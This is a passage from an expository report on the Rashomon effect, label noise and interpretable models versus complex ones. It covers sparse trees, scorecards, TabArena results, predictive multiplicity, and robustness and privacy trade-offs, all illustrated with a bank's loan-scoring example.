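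A higher variance makes the training error a less reliable guide to new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in the true Rashomon set satisfies

> L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) ln(N/δ) + √[(2σ²/n) ln(N/δ)],

where N is the number of models in that set, σ² is the largest variance among them and n is the number of training records. Suppose the bank has 10,000 past loans and 100,000 good models, the worst of which errs on 15% of cases. With δ at 0.01, the bound is 2.1 percentage points. Flipping 20% of the outcomes raises it to 2.7 points for the same models. This is a limit on overfitting, so a higher value leaves room for more of it without proving that any occurs.

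The analyst sees the overfitting in cross-validation and moves to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding label noise to four real datasets. As the noise increased, the gap between training and held-out accuracy widened for CART trees of a given depth, and cross-validation chose shallower trees. With gradient-boosted trees, it chose fewer trees. An analyst who stops at this step already has a simpler model that does at least as well on held-out data as the more complex ones.

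The final claim is that good models make up a larger share of the simpler class. Allowing decision trees one more level adds many more bad trees than good ones, so the Rashomon ratio falls as the trees get deeper. Semenova and colleagues prove this for full trees with yes-or-no inputs, under two main assumptions. The first is that some group of inputs is too weak to produce a good tree by itself. The second is that in every good tree, each leaf gets at least θn more records right than wrong, where θ is the tolerance.

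They consider both assumptions typical in practice, but the one about leaves is demanding. With a tolerance of five points, each leaf needs a margin of 5% of the records, so a tree can have at most 20 leaves and a full tree at most four levels. Noise lowers both limits. A tree with an error of 26% has a total margin of 48% (74% right minus 26% wrong), so it can have at most nine leaves, and a full tree at most three levels.

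The experiments cover more cases than the proof. Semenova and colleagues calculated ratios for 19 datasets, using trees of depth one to seven or linear models with one to four inputs, and the ratio fell as the models became more complex. But the ratio compares each model with the best in its own class, so a high ratio for shallow trees doesn't mean that they match deep ones. The analyst learns whether they do from cross-validation.

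Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set even when the analyst keeps the same model class. Semenova and colleagues listed every good tree of depth four for 12 datasets while flipping up to 25% of the labels, with 25 random draws at each noise level. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. They acknowledge that this link is supported mostly by experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds. Not all of the additional trees are useful. *REALITrees* (2026) presents a method for choosing which cases to label next, and flips 5% to 45% of the labels to test whether the method can still find the real pattern among the many hypotheses that noise adds.

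*Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much simplification to expect when an analyst adds a penalty, λ, to a model's error for each unit of complexity, such as a leaf. Because flips multiply every gap by 1 − 2ρ, choosing a model on noisy labels is equivalent, on average, to choosing it on the original labels with a penalty of λ/(1 − 2ρ). If the bank requires each leaf to reduce the error by 0.3 points, each leaf has to reduce the original error by 0.5 points when 20% of the outcomes are flipped.

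Boner and colleagues tested this on four datasets about reoffending and four about credit, with up to 30% noise added. They combined 250 noisy copies of each dataset to approximate the average over all possible flips. The best trees had about ten leaves or fewer before noise was added, and they lost leaves as the noise increased. Their accuracy on test records without added noise changed very little, so the lost leaves had contributed little to accuracy. Boner and colleagues caution that a single noisy copy of a small dataset may give a different tree from the average. The equivalence also requires every label to be equally likely to flip, but some borrowers are probably much more predictable than others.

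### Rudin's division and her reply to Breiman

Rudin uses this theory to divide prediction tasks into two kinds. In noisy tasks, such as predicting reoffending, credit default or equipment failure, the outcome is partly random given the inputs. In non-noisy tasks, such as recognizing whether a photograph contains a chair, the inputs determine the answer. She places computer vision and natural language processing in the non-noisy group, where very large neural networks dominate. She writes that such networks have made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

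She came to this view through her work on manhole fires and explosions in New York City, which she began in 2007. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines predicted no better than logistic regression, but the power engineers could understand the logistic regression. Their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved accuracy.

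The division is also part of Rudin's reply to Breiman, who thought accuracy generally required complexity. Several of his problems, such as predicting ozone levels, were noisy, so she would expect them to have many good models, including simple ones. She thinks he missed the simple ones because the only simple models he considered were linear models and CART trees. A linear model must change its risk score by the same amount for every year of age, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model can follow this pattern because it adds up a separate curve for each input, and a person can still read it.

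Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), made a similar objection when Breiman's article appeared. Hoadley found that all his models using 27 to 36 borrower characteristics performed equally well on test data. One of his scorecards slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

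Breiman's results partly support her. His forest beat the CART tree by only a little on diabetes, a noisy task, but by a lot on printed letters, where each letter has one right answer. However, manhole fires and credit scores are only two cases, so they can't establish how often simple models match complex ones on noisy tasks.

It is also harder to tell whether the evidence covers language tasks than vision tasks. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and the same opening words can continue in many ways. This makes the task noisy by Rudin's definition, yet large networks dominate it. The bound on overfitting suggests that the amount of training data may be one reason. With a billion training records instead of 10,000, the 2.7 points in the earlier example drop below 0.01, and cross-validation gives the analyst little reason to simplify. The pressure towards simple models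 therefore depends on limited data as well as noise. Bank loan records are often limited enough for this to matter, unlike the vast amount of text available for training language models.

### Large Rashomon sets without much noise

Noise isn't necessary for a large Rashomon set. In their experiment on 38 datasets, Semenova and colleagues found relatively large Rashomon ratios in some low-noise datasets too, including Voting and the pulsar dataset HTRU_2.

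To see how this could happen, they examined two bell-shaped groups of cases like those in Coupkova and Boutin's example, with one input and a cut-off between the groups. Their numerical calculations suggest that the Rashomon set is smallest when the groups' centres are about two standard deviations apart and grows as the groups move closer together or further apart.

| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Error of the best cut-off | Width of the range of good cut-offs (tolerance of five points), in standard deviations |
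|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 16% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.6 |

When the groups overlap heavily, no cut-off does well and many do about equally badly. When the groups are far apart, almost any cut-off in the wide gap between them works. Semenova and colleagues checked this pattern numerically but did not fully prove it, so they present it as a conjecture. Here too, all the cut-offs are equally simple, so the pattern doesn't show whether a simpler model exists.

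Wide separation also explains why almost any method does well on the MNIST handwritten digits, according to Rudin and colleagues. Even there, separation depends on the task, since none of the sampled trees distinguished 4s from 9s well.

At the other extreme, Rashomon sets can be very small when a complicated function produces the outcomes without noise. A trained complex model is such a function, so a simple copy of it will usually lose accuracy. A simple model trained on the real outcomes doesn't have this problem, so the bank should train its scorecard on what past borrowers did rather than on what its forest predicted.

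### Three causes of having many good models

The reasons many good models exist matter for the least-capable-model rule. Parikh sorts these causes into three groups. Statistical causes are small samples and noise. Structural causes are features of the problem, such as a loss with several equally low minima or an important variable that nobody recorded. Procedural causes come from how people train models, such as using random starting points, stopping early and leaving some kinds of model out of the search.

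More data reduces only statistical multiplicity. Researchers need different data or additional assumptions to resolve structural multiplicity. Better algorithms or a wider choice of models could in principle reduce procedural multiplicity, though Parikh notes that practical limits often prevent this.

When the tolerance is fixed, more than one model can remain acceptable even with infinite data, which qualifies Parikh's claim that statistical multiplicity then vanishes. If chance determines 20% of outcomes, as in the earlier example, the two models remain three points apart however many loans the bank records. A bank that can accept a loss of four points can therefore keep using the simple model. More data only removes uncertainty about which model is better and by how much.

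In large neural networks, structural and procedural causes produce many good models that don't help in applying the rule. Reordering the neurons in a ten-neuron layer gives about 3.6 million versions of a network that all compute the same thing. Different random starts also tend to give different networks of similar quality, as Breiman found. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) studies such sets by training one architecture repeatedly under different random settings and keeping the near-best results. A developer who trained a language model 100 times this way could end up with 100 almost equally good models and still not know whether a smaller one would do, because all 100 would have the same architecture.

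### Sorting the uses of general-purpose models

Rudin treats language processing as a single category, but people use general-purpose models, such as large language models, for both noisy and determinate tasks, so how far the noise argument applies depends on the task.

| Use | What settles the right answer | How far the noise argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Later events, partly by chance | Fully to repeated cases with tabular data, partly to one-off questions |
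| Advice | Facts, the person's aims and later events | Only to the predictions it contains |
| Extraction | The document | Hardly at all |
| Coding | The specification | Hardly at all |
| Proof | The rules of logic | Not at all |

The evidence applies most directly to forecasting when the same question comes up for many people and there are records of past cases. Rudin and colleagues expect simple models to be accurate enough to predict reoffending, loan default and many healthcare outcomes, such as readmission and death. A bank that uses a language model to score loan applications from tabular data could probably replace it with a scorecard.

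A one-off question, such as whether two governments will sign a treaty by June, is also uncertain, and chance limits what a more capable forecaster can add. If chance reverses 20% of outcomes, nobody can get the error below 20%. This is some reason to think that a weaker language model could come close to a stronger one. But a scorecard or a seven-leaf tree isn't a realistic option, because there is no long table of similar treaties to train it on, and the forecaster has to read the news.

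Advice combines several kinds of task. Chance partly determines whether a career change works out, but not whether two medicines interact dangerously. The people who judge the advice can also add noise. If raters mark each answer as right or wrong and make random mistakes 20% of the time, a five-point difference in quality between two models will appear as three points. As with clerical errors in loan records, the weaker model looks closer to sufficient although its advice is no better. A developer who knows the raters' error rate, ρ, can recover the real gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2ρ, provided the rate is the same for both models.

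In extraction, a model copies specific facts out of documents, such as the amount due on an invoice. The document normally determines the correct answer, so any case for a simple model depends on how easy the documents are to read. If every invoice uses the same form, a short rule that reads one position on the page may be enough. Contracts in ordinary prose can state the same term in many ways, and finding it may require a model with a broad command of language. The company can compare a simple rule with a language model on a sample of its own documents.

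Coding and proof are the tasks least like those the evidence covers. Proofs are either valid or invalid, and the same kind of strict test applies to programs with a clear specification. Even if many different programs would satisfy a request, it doesn't follow that many models can write one. The relation between a specification and a working program is more like the complicated, noiseless functions for which Rashomon sets are extremely small. Small differences in accuracy can also add up over a long task, because one mistake can spoil later steps. A vague specification adds some uncertainty about what the customer wants, but it doesn't make the program easier to write. A weaker language model may still be good enough for routine code, but only tests on code can establish that.

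## Finding the simpler model and measuring the accuracy it gives up

For tabular data, the bank can measure how much accuracy a simple model gives up by fitting it and a complex model to the same past loans, then comparing their errors on loans not used to fit either model. The comparison is fair only if each model is close to the best of its kind. Otherwise, the bank may think it needs a forest only because it fitted the scorecard carelessly, or underestimate the accuracy the scorecard gives up because it didn't tune the forest.

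### Optimal sparse trees

CART grows a tree from the top down. It picks the split that most improves the fit, then the best split within each branch, and never revisits a choice. It can therefore miss a split that looks poor by itself but makes later splits very useful. Methods for optimal sparse trees instead look for the tree t with the lowest value of

> Obj(t) = L̂(t) + λH(t),

where L̂(t) is the training error, H(t) is the number of leaves and λ is the penalty per leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of the records, or about 105 of the 10,459 loans in the FICO data.

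No known method reliably finishes this search in the worst case. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) note in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* that 10 yes-or-no inputs allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth four or less. A computer checking a billion trees per second would need about 30,000 years to check them all.

Current programs finish because they can rule out most trees without evaluating them. GOSDT, which found the seven-leaf FICO tree in 8.1 seconds, divides the problem into groups of records, solves each group once and reuses the answer in every tree that contains the group. It also calculates the lowest objective that any completed version of an unfinished tree could reach. If it has already found a tree with a lower objective, it drops the unfinished tree and every tree that could be built from it. A later version first trains a complex model to guide the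 search, which saves a lot of computation.

The main benefit of this extra work seems to be a smaller tree. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran GOSDT and ordinary top-down trees on 79 datasets with two outcomes each, limiting the ordinary trees to depth six. The ordinary trees predicted only slightly better. GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes but took about 100 times as long to train. So GOSDT may not do much better than CART if CART does badly on the bank's loans, but if CART needs a large tree to do well, GOSDT may find a small one that predicts about as well.

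### Listing every good tree

Xin and colleagues also built TreeFARMS, the first program to list every good sparse tree for a dataset. It runs GOSDT to find the lowest objective, then counts a tree as good if its objective is at most (1 + ε) times that value. The tolerance ε is a proportion of the whole objective, which is the error plus a penalty of λ for each leaf. Suppose the best tree has seven leaves and an error of 28%, and λ is 0.01. Its objective is 0.35, so with ε at 10% the threshold is 0.385. Another seven-leaf tree can then have an error of up to 31.5%, and a four-leaf tree up to 34.5%.

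TreeFARMS then repeats the search, dropping an unfinished tree only if no completed version could get under the threshold. For example, if an unfinished tree has five leaves and the settled ones already misjudge 34% of all records, its objective would be at least 0.34 + 0.05 = 0.39 even if the other leaves made no mistakes. TreeFARMS can therefore discard the tree and all its extensions. It can discard more trees when some records have identical inputs but different outcomes, because any tree must treat those records alike and so get some of them wrong. If the settled leaves misjudge only 30% of records but the other leaves must misjudge at least another 4% for this reason, the objective is again at least 0.39.

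Finally, TreeFARMS assembles the good trees from the pieces that remain. It stores pieces with the same objective together, which saves a lot of memory because there are only about as many possible error values as records. Xin and colleagues ran it on a 48-core server with a memory limit of 200 gigabytes. The counts below are their running times multiplied by the number of trees found per second.

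| Data | Records | Yes-or-no inputs | Tolerance (ε) | Time | Good trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,907 | 12 | 10% | 3 seconds | 265,000 |
| Monks-2 (artificial puzzle) | 169 | 11 | 10% | 46 seconds | 106 million |
| FICO (credit) | 10,459 | 17 | 10% | 64 minutes | 81,000 |
| Voting (US Congress) | 435 | 32 | 15% | 17 seconds | 1 |

The COMPAS data record whether people were arrested again within two years of release. ProPublica published them in 2016 while investigating a risk-scoring tool of the same name. In the three seconds TreeFARMS took to find the 265,000 good trees for these data, a random forest produced only about 200 of them. When Xin and colleagues halved the leaf penalty to 0.005 and raised the tolerance to 15%, the number of good trees rose to about 10¹². That is too many to store, so TreeFARMS draws a random sample from them.

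Such counts depend heavily on the settings. The Voting data have only one good tree here, although three-quarters of the random depth-seven trees that Semenova and colleagues sampled were within five points of the best accuracy. This is partly because a proportional tolerance is strict when the best objective is small. For example, if the best objective were 0.06, a 15% tolerance would allow an increase of only 0.009, less than the penalty for one more leaf. The number of good trees alone therefore doesn't establish that those trees are accurate or that the task needs a complex model.

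The list of "every good tree" is also limited to trees made from the questions the analyst prepared. For COMPAS, these included whether the person was under 21 and whether they had more than three prior offences. If the analyst leaves out a useful cut-off, no tree on the list will use it.

The bank needs only one acceptable tree to apply the least-capable-model rule, and GOSDT can find one much faster than the full list can be computed. The full list is useful when the bank has requirements that the objective leaves out. According to Rudin and colleagues, users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they get, because they can see its flaws. With the list, a loan officer can reject every tree that gives a lower risk to borrowers with more missed payments, then choose the smallest of the rest. TimberTrek, an interactive tool, lets people browse such lists, and Rudin and colleagues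 show it displaying the 1,365 best trees for COMPAS. Good trees can still disagree about individual borrowers, which matters when the bank checks whether its choice is safe.

The list also helps when one outcome is rare. In one of Xin and colleagues' examples, the tree with the best objective had a single leaf, so it gave everyone the same forecast. A six-leaf tree was best on balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight. They prove that if the threshold is high enough, a list made using ordinary accuracy contains all the trees that are good by balanced accuracy, so the bank doesn't have to search again.

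### Additive models and scorecards

A tree combines inputs by asking about them in sequence, whereas a generalised additive model adds up one curve for each:

> g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

Here E[y | x] is the expected outcome for a borrower with inputs x, β₀ is a constant and each f is one of the curves. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, g converts the probability into log-odds, so the sum can take any value.

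There are several ways to fit the curves. One uses smooth functions with a penalty for wiggling. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up many very small trees to form a step-shaped curve for each input. Sparse versions also penalise the number of steps, which removes weak inputs. The program FastSparse took 3.15 seconds to fit a sparse model to the FICO data, and the model used only 11 of the 23 inputs.

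Additive models fit poorly when the effect of one input depends on another. An EBM can add terms for selected pairs of inputs to deal with this, but those terms are harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates the problem with bicycle rentals. Rentals peak at commuting times on working days and around midday on other days, so a single curve for the hour of the day averages two different patterns. The model with pair terms needed one curve and seven two-dimensional surfaces to describe the effect of the hour.

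The paper's method, CALM, instead gives an input several curves and uses simple conditions to choose between them. On the rental data, it closed 83% of the gap in test error between the plain additive model and the one with pairs. Across 24 datasets, it never did worse than the plain model, and it matched or beat the model with pairs on more than half. Participants in a 25-person study answered questions more accurately from CALM's plots than from the surfaces. CALM uses a complex model to find where inputs interact, but then fits its curves to the real outcomes. So a bank following the rule may need to train a more complex model than the one it deploys.

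A scorecard is an additive model with whole-number points. Rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression to get these points can badly distort their relative sizes. If three warning signs have coefficients of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3, rounding gives 0, 1 and 1 points, which drops the first sign and makes the other two equal. Multiplying by 2.3 first gives 0.92, 2.07 and 2.99, which round to 1, 2 and 3 and almost keep the original proportions. FasterRisk, a program for fitting scorecards, looks for small sets of inputs that predict well and tries many such multipliers before rounding. The number of possible input sets grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this search is also hard in the worst case. Rudin and colleagues say that FasterRisk, TreeFARMS and a similar program for additive models can handle most problems of reasonable size in minutes.

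### Two comparisons on the FICO data

Rudin and colleagues report both accuracy and the area under the curve (AUC) for the seven algorithms they ran on the FICO data. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so it doesn't depend on the bank's cut-off for granting a loan. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. One AUC point, or 0.01, means one more pair in every hundred is ranked correctly.

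The same data also appear in *TabArena*, a benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) designed to measure each kind of model at its best. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, each a real prediction task with between 500 and 250,000 training records. They then compared 16 kinds of model, trying each with its default settings and most with 200 random variations as well. They also combined the variations of each kind into a weighted blend, which the TabArena column below uses.

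| Model | Accuracy, Duke comparison | AUC, Duke comparison | AUC, TabArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 | 0.793 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 | 0.797 to 0.799 |
| Neural networks | 72.2% | 0.792 | 0.795 to 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| Additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 | 0.799 |

In the comparison by Rudin and colleagues, logistic regression scores 4.4 AUC points higher than the random forest, but in TabArena it scores 0.7 points lower. The data preparation and test splits differ, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal, but the forest's low score in Rudin and colleagues' comparison is probably weak evidence of what forests can do on this task. The additive model does well in both comparisons. It has the highest AUC in the one by Rudin and colleagues, and in TabArena it is only 0.2 points below the highest AUC of 0.801.

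FastSparse's 11-input model had an AUC of 0.790 in a single test and an accuracy of 72.3%, about the same as the seven-leaf tree's. Both models' accuracy is less than two percentage points below that of the best model in the Duke table, a difference within the uncertainty of the scores.

The logistic regression's TabArena result also shows that a low-ranked model can score close to the best one. On the FICO data, it came second to last, ahead only of a method that copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases, but it was just 1.5 AUC points below the best model.

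### Results across many datasets

FICO is one dataset, and people who work on interpretable models have studied it closely. Billa and colleagues conducted the widest survey of such models, covering 216 real datasets. They tested seven methods on the 79 datasets with two possible outcomes and nine on the 137 with numerical outcomes, such as prices. The paper's total of sixteen methods counts some twice because they appear in both groups. The researchers gave each method up to 50 tuning attempts and tested it on a quarter of the data at a time.

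For numerical outcomes, EBMs came first, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models were near the bottom. For outcomes with two possible values, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a method that treats the inputs as independent, did poorly. The other methods' scores overlapped too much to rank them clearly. A bank that prefers a tree to an additive model therefore probably loses little accuracy by choosing it. But the study compares interpretable methods only with one another, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the bank would lose by giving up a forest.

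TabArena compares simple and complex models, and the complex ones lead. It uses Elo, the chess rating system, in which a model rated 400 points above another is expected to win about ten times as often as it loses. The table shows the highest rating for each kind of model and its rank among all 16.

| Model | Rank | Elo rating | Average reduction in error available from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
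| RealMLP (neural network) | 1 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 3 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 5 | 1446 | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 7 | 1414 | 8.3% |
| EBM (additive, with pairs) | 11 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 15 | 919 | 30.6% |

By these ratings, an EBM should beat LightGBM on about 20% of tasks, and a linear model should beat LightGBM on about 3%. The last column gives a better idea of how much accuracy the simpler model gives up. For tasks with two outcomes, Erickson and colleagues define error as 1 minus the AUC, so an EBM with an AUC of 0.80 has an error of 0.20. Cutting that error by 14.4% would raise the AUC to about 0.83.

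TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on a very large number of tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. It accepts at most 10,000 training records. For larger tables, Erickson and colleagues substituted the score of an untuned random forest, which lowers TabPFNv2's rating. On the 33 datasets it can handle, it beat the other models by a large margin. This matters for the argument from noise, that limited data should push analysts towards simple models, because TabPFNv2 is a complex model that does best on small datasets. Its training on other tables perhaps makes up for the shortage of records.

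Newer foundation models have since appeared, including TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, used TabArena's results to test whether a dataset's measurable properties can predict whether a foundation model will beat other models on it. Of the hundreds of properties they considered, such as the number of records and how strongly the columns are related, only one was reliably associated with the size of the foundation models' lead. Using it to predict the winner on a new dataset was no better than always picking the kind of model that won more often.

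With only 51 datasets, Herre and colleagues may have missed real patterns. But Billa and colleagues also failed to predict which interpretable method would do best on data with two outcomes. For now, the bank has to test a simple model on its own loans to find out how much accuracy the model gives up.

### The gap in points

The Elo ratings combine all 51 tasks and count a narrow loss the same as a large one. Erickson and colleagues also publish scores for each task. The table below gives the scores for five tasks, using the blended versions of the EBM, the logistic regression and XGBoost. The last column gives the highest AUC from any of the 16 kinds of model at any setting.

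| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on credit cards | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Loan risk in Germany | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.793 | 0.796 |
| Company bankruptcy in Poland | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Blood donors returning | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Drivers accepting coupons | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.843 | 0.852 |

On 19 of TabArena's tasks with two outcomes, including these five and FICO, the EBM and XGBoost each had the higher AUC nine times and they tied once. XGBoost led by 3.6 points on the coupon task, but neither led by more than 1.6 points on any other. XGBoost's lead in the overall ratings must therefore come largely from other tasks. It had the lower error on nine of ten tasks with numerical outcomes, sometimes by a lot.

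The exception among those ten was predicting people's healthcare expenses, where the EBM beat every other kind of model. This fits Rudin's division between noisy and non-noisy tasks, because healthcare expenses depend partly on who happens to fall ill. By contrast, physical laws largely determine how loud an aircraft wing is in a wind tunnel, and the EBM's error in predicting this was 34% higher than XGBoost's and 80% higher than the best model's.

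The coupon task doesn't fit so well. The recorded inputs don't fully determine whether a driver accepts a coupon, so Rudin would presumably call the task noisy. Yet the best model led the EBM by 4.5 points and logistic regression by almost 12. Noise limits how accurate any model can be, but the predictable part of the outcome can still follow a complicated pattern.

The credit card and bankruptcy tasks also show why the bank should try more than one kind of simple model. Logistic regression is 4.3 points below the best model on credit cards and 9 points below on bankruptcy. If the bank tried only logistic regression, it would conclude that it needed a complex model, but the EBM reduces those gaps to 0.4 and 1.7 points.

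### How the tolerance decides

Rudin and colleagues write that there is "no accuracy/interpretability trade-off in many domains", and that opaque models have no performance advantage for tabular data. They are referring mainly to noisy problems. TabArena's results suggest that complex models usually keep a lead, though often a small one. Both descriptions can fit the same scores, depending on how large a loss one is willing to ignore. The next table shows how many of the 19 tasks have a simple model within a given distance of the best AUC.

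| Tolerance, in AUC points | Tasks where the EBM is good enough | Tasks where logistic regression is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| 1 | 10 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| 2 | 17 of 19 | 9 of 19 |
| 5 | 19 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The EBM is within five points of the best model on all 19 tasks, so there is no trade-off at that tolerance. Semenova and colleagues used a tolerance of about that size for accuracy in their experiment on 38 datasets. With a tolerance of half a point, the trade-off remains on 13 tasks. The median gap between the EBM and the best model is 0.9 points.

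TabArena makes the gap look larger than it would be for most users. The best of many scores is partly due to luck, and few organisations would try 16 kinds of model with 200 variations each. The datasets are also fixed, so the benchmark can't measure gains from using a readable model to help correct the data, as Rudin's team did in its work on manhole fires.

Other features of the TabArena comparison make simple models look better than they are. The EBM's scores come from averaging several fitted copies, and the EBM can include terms for pairs of inputs, so the deployed model would be much harder to read than an eight-line scorecard. TabArena doesn't include scorecards or optimal sparse trees. The evidence that these lose little accuracy comes from individual datasets such as FICO, and logistic regression's results show that a more restricted model can lose much more than an EBM.

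A bank with few records would also have trouble detecting some of the gaps. On the German loan data (1,000 borrowers), the EBM was 0.9 points below the best model, but each model's score varied by about two points from one test split to another. On the credit card data, the scores varied by only about 0.4 points, so the 4.3-point loss from using logistic regression is clearly real.

The bank can't get its tolerance from the benchmarks, because the cost of a misjudged loan depends on the business. If one AUC point is worth millions a year to a large lender, a tolerance of five points would be hard to defend. A small lender might give up two points for a model that its staff can check by hand. Near the rule's requirement, u₀, even a small gap in AUC can change which model the rule selects. If the bank requires an AUC of 0.79 on the FICO data, the EBM passes with 0.799 and TabArena's logistic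 regression fails with 0.786. If it requires 0.78, both pass, and the rule selects the logistic regression.

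## Checking whether a simpler or weaker model is safer

Suppose the bank has found a scorecard that forecasts default accurately enough. The least-capable-model rule favours the scorecard on the premise that extra capability creates risk. But the bank can't tell from accuracy alone whether the scorecard is safer, because models with the same accuracy can treat individual borrowers differently and fail under different conditions.

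### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

A model's training data and test score often don't determine how it will behave when conditions change, a problem called underspecification. Parikh cites D'Amour and colleagues (2022), who found that neural networks with similar scores on held-out data could behave very differently when the data shifted. Changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, made a substantial difference to that behavior.

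Simple models can have the same problem. Two eight-line scorecards, one relying mainly on income and the other on the value of the borrower's house, might be equally accurate on loans made while house prices were rising. But if prices fell, the second could start approving many borrowers who later default. The bank could not predict this from the scorecard's test score or its number of lines.

Models can also disagree about individuals even when conditions stay the same, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* describes two measures of it. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least two good models disagree. Discrepancy is the largest number of predictions that could change if one good model replaced another. Marx and colleagues (2020) introduced both measures. According to Parikh, they found that more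 than 10% of people got a different classification depending on the choice of model.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measured the disagreement for a real decision. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and staff consider its output when they advise on parole. An outside audit had recommended replacing it with CatBoost, a boosted-tree model. Singh and Castillo trained CatBoost and whole-number scorecards on past releases, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy was 70.0% for the scorecards, 70.7% for CatBoost and 55.3% for RisCanvi.

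The two new kinds of model still treated groups differently. CatBoost's false alarm rate differed by up to 11.4 percentage points between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, compared with 2.5 points for the scorecards. On the training data, the scorecards had the larger gap, at 30.1 points compared with 17.8 for CatBoost, so comparing the models only on these older records would have made the scorecards look less fair.

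Singh and Castillo then collected 78 scorecards with nearly the same performance and similarly small gaps between groups. Two scorecards picked at random gave the same answer for 91% of people. All 78 gave the same answer for about 70% of people, so for the other 30%, the answer depended on which scorecard the prison used. Most of these people were close to the cut-off between low and high risk.

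Similar accuracy didn't guarantee even this much agreement. Singh and Castillo proved a lower limit on how often a set of models must agree, given their average error. If 78 models each misjudge 30% of people, and their mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across everyone, two models picked at random will agree on only about 57% of people. The scorecards agreed more often because they tended to misjudge the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as small gaps between groups, may also have increased agreement by ruling out some models.

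The least-capable-model rule is little help in choosing among 78 scorecards of the same kind. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of them produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This cut the false-alarm rate from 43.0% for a single scorecard to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. A bank that approved every applicant whom at least one good scorecard favoured would likewise have fewer unfair refusals but more defaults.

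The number of good models doesn't reliably indicate how much they disagree. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, researchers trained groups of 100 neural networks, varying one random element at a time. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer good networks than changing the order of the training data, but those networks disagreed more. The bank therefore has to compare the candidates' answers for the same applicants.

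### Attacks and leaks

Simple models can also be easy to fool. Suppose the first rule in a list predicts repayment for anyone with no missed payments. An applicant who hides a missed payment will get a favourable prediction, whatever the later rules are. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that short rule lists are generally vulnerable to small changes like this one, unless one outcome is much more common than the other. Their proof covers only simple models, so it doesn't establish that a forest would be harder to fool. They also cite earlier work in which larger neural networks tended to be more vulnerable than smaller ones.

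Small trees are better for privacy. Hsu and colleagues show that the amount of information a tree can reveal about its training data has an upper limit roughly proportional to its number of leaves. The limit on what a tree can reveal about past borrowers is therefore much lower with seven leaves than with hundreds.

A large Rashomon set can make up for some of a single tree's fragility. If applicants learn to fool the deployed tree, the bank can switch to another accurate tree without training a new one. The replacement has to be different enough, because for any two models

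> |L′(f) − L′(f̂)| ≤ H′(f, f̂),

where f̂ is the model under attack, f is the replacement, L′ is a model's error on the altered applications, and H′ is the share of those applications on which the two disagree. Suppose the attack makes the deployed tree wrong 70% of the time. A replacement that disagrees with it on 10% of the altered applications must still be wrong at least 60% of the time. One that disagrees on half of them could have an error as low as 20%.

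Hsu and colleagues tested this with trees from TreeFARMS, the program that lists every good sparse tree. They altered inputs so that the best tree would misclassify them, then tried the other trees on the same inputs. The more a tree's predictions on unaltered inputs differed from the best tree's, the better it tended to withstand the attack.

The same variety helps an attacker recover the training data. In another experiment, Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and gave as many as 200 of the trees to a program that tries to reconstruct the records. The program made fewer errors when it had more trees and when the trees differed more. The bank can limit this risk by publishing one tree and keeping the rest private, although it may reveal another tree each time it switches in response to an attack. Because the experiment used only 100 records, we can't infer from it how much a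 bank with 10,000 loans would leak.

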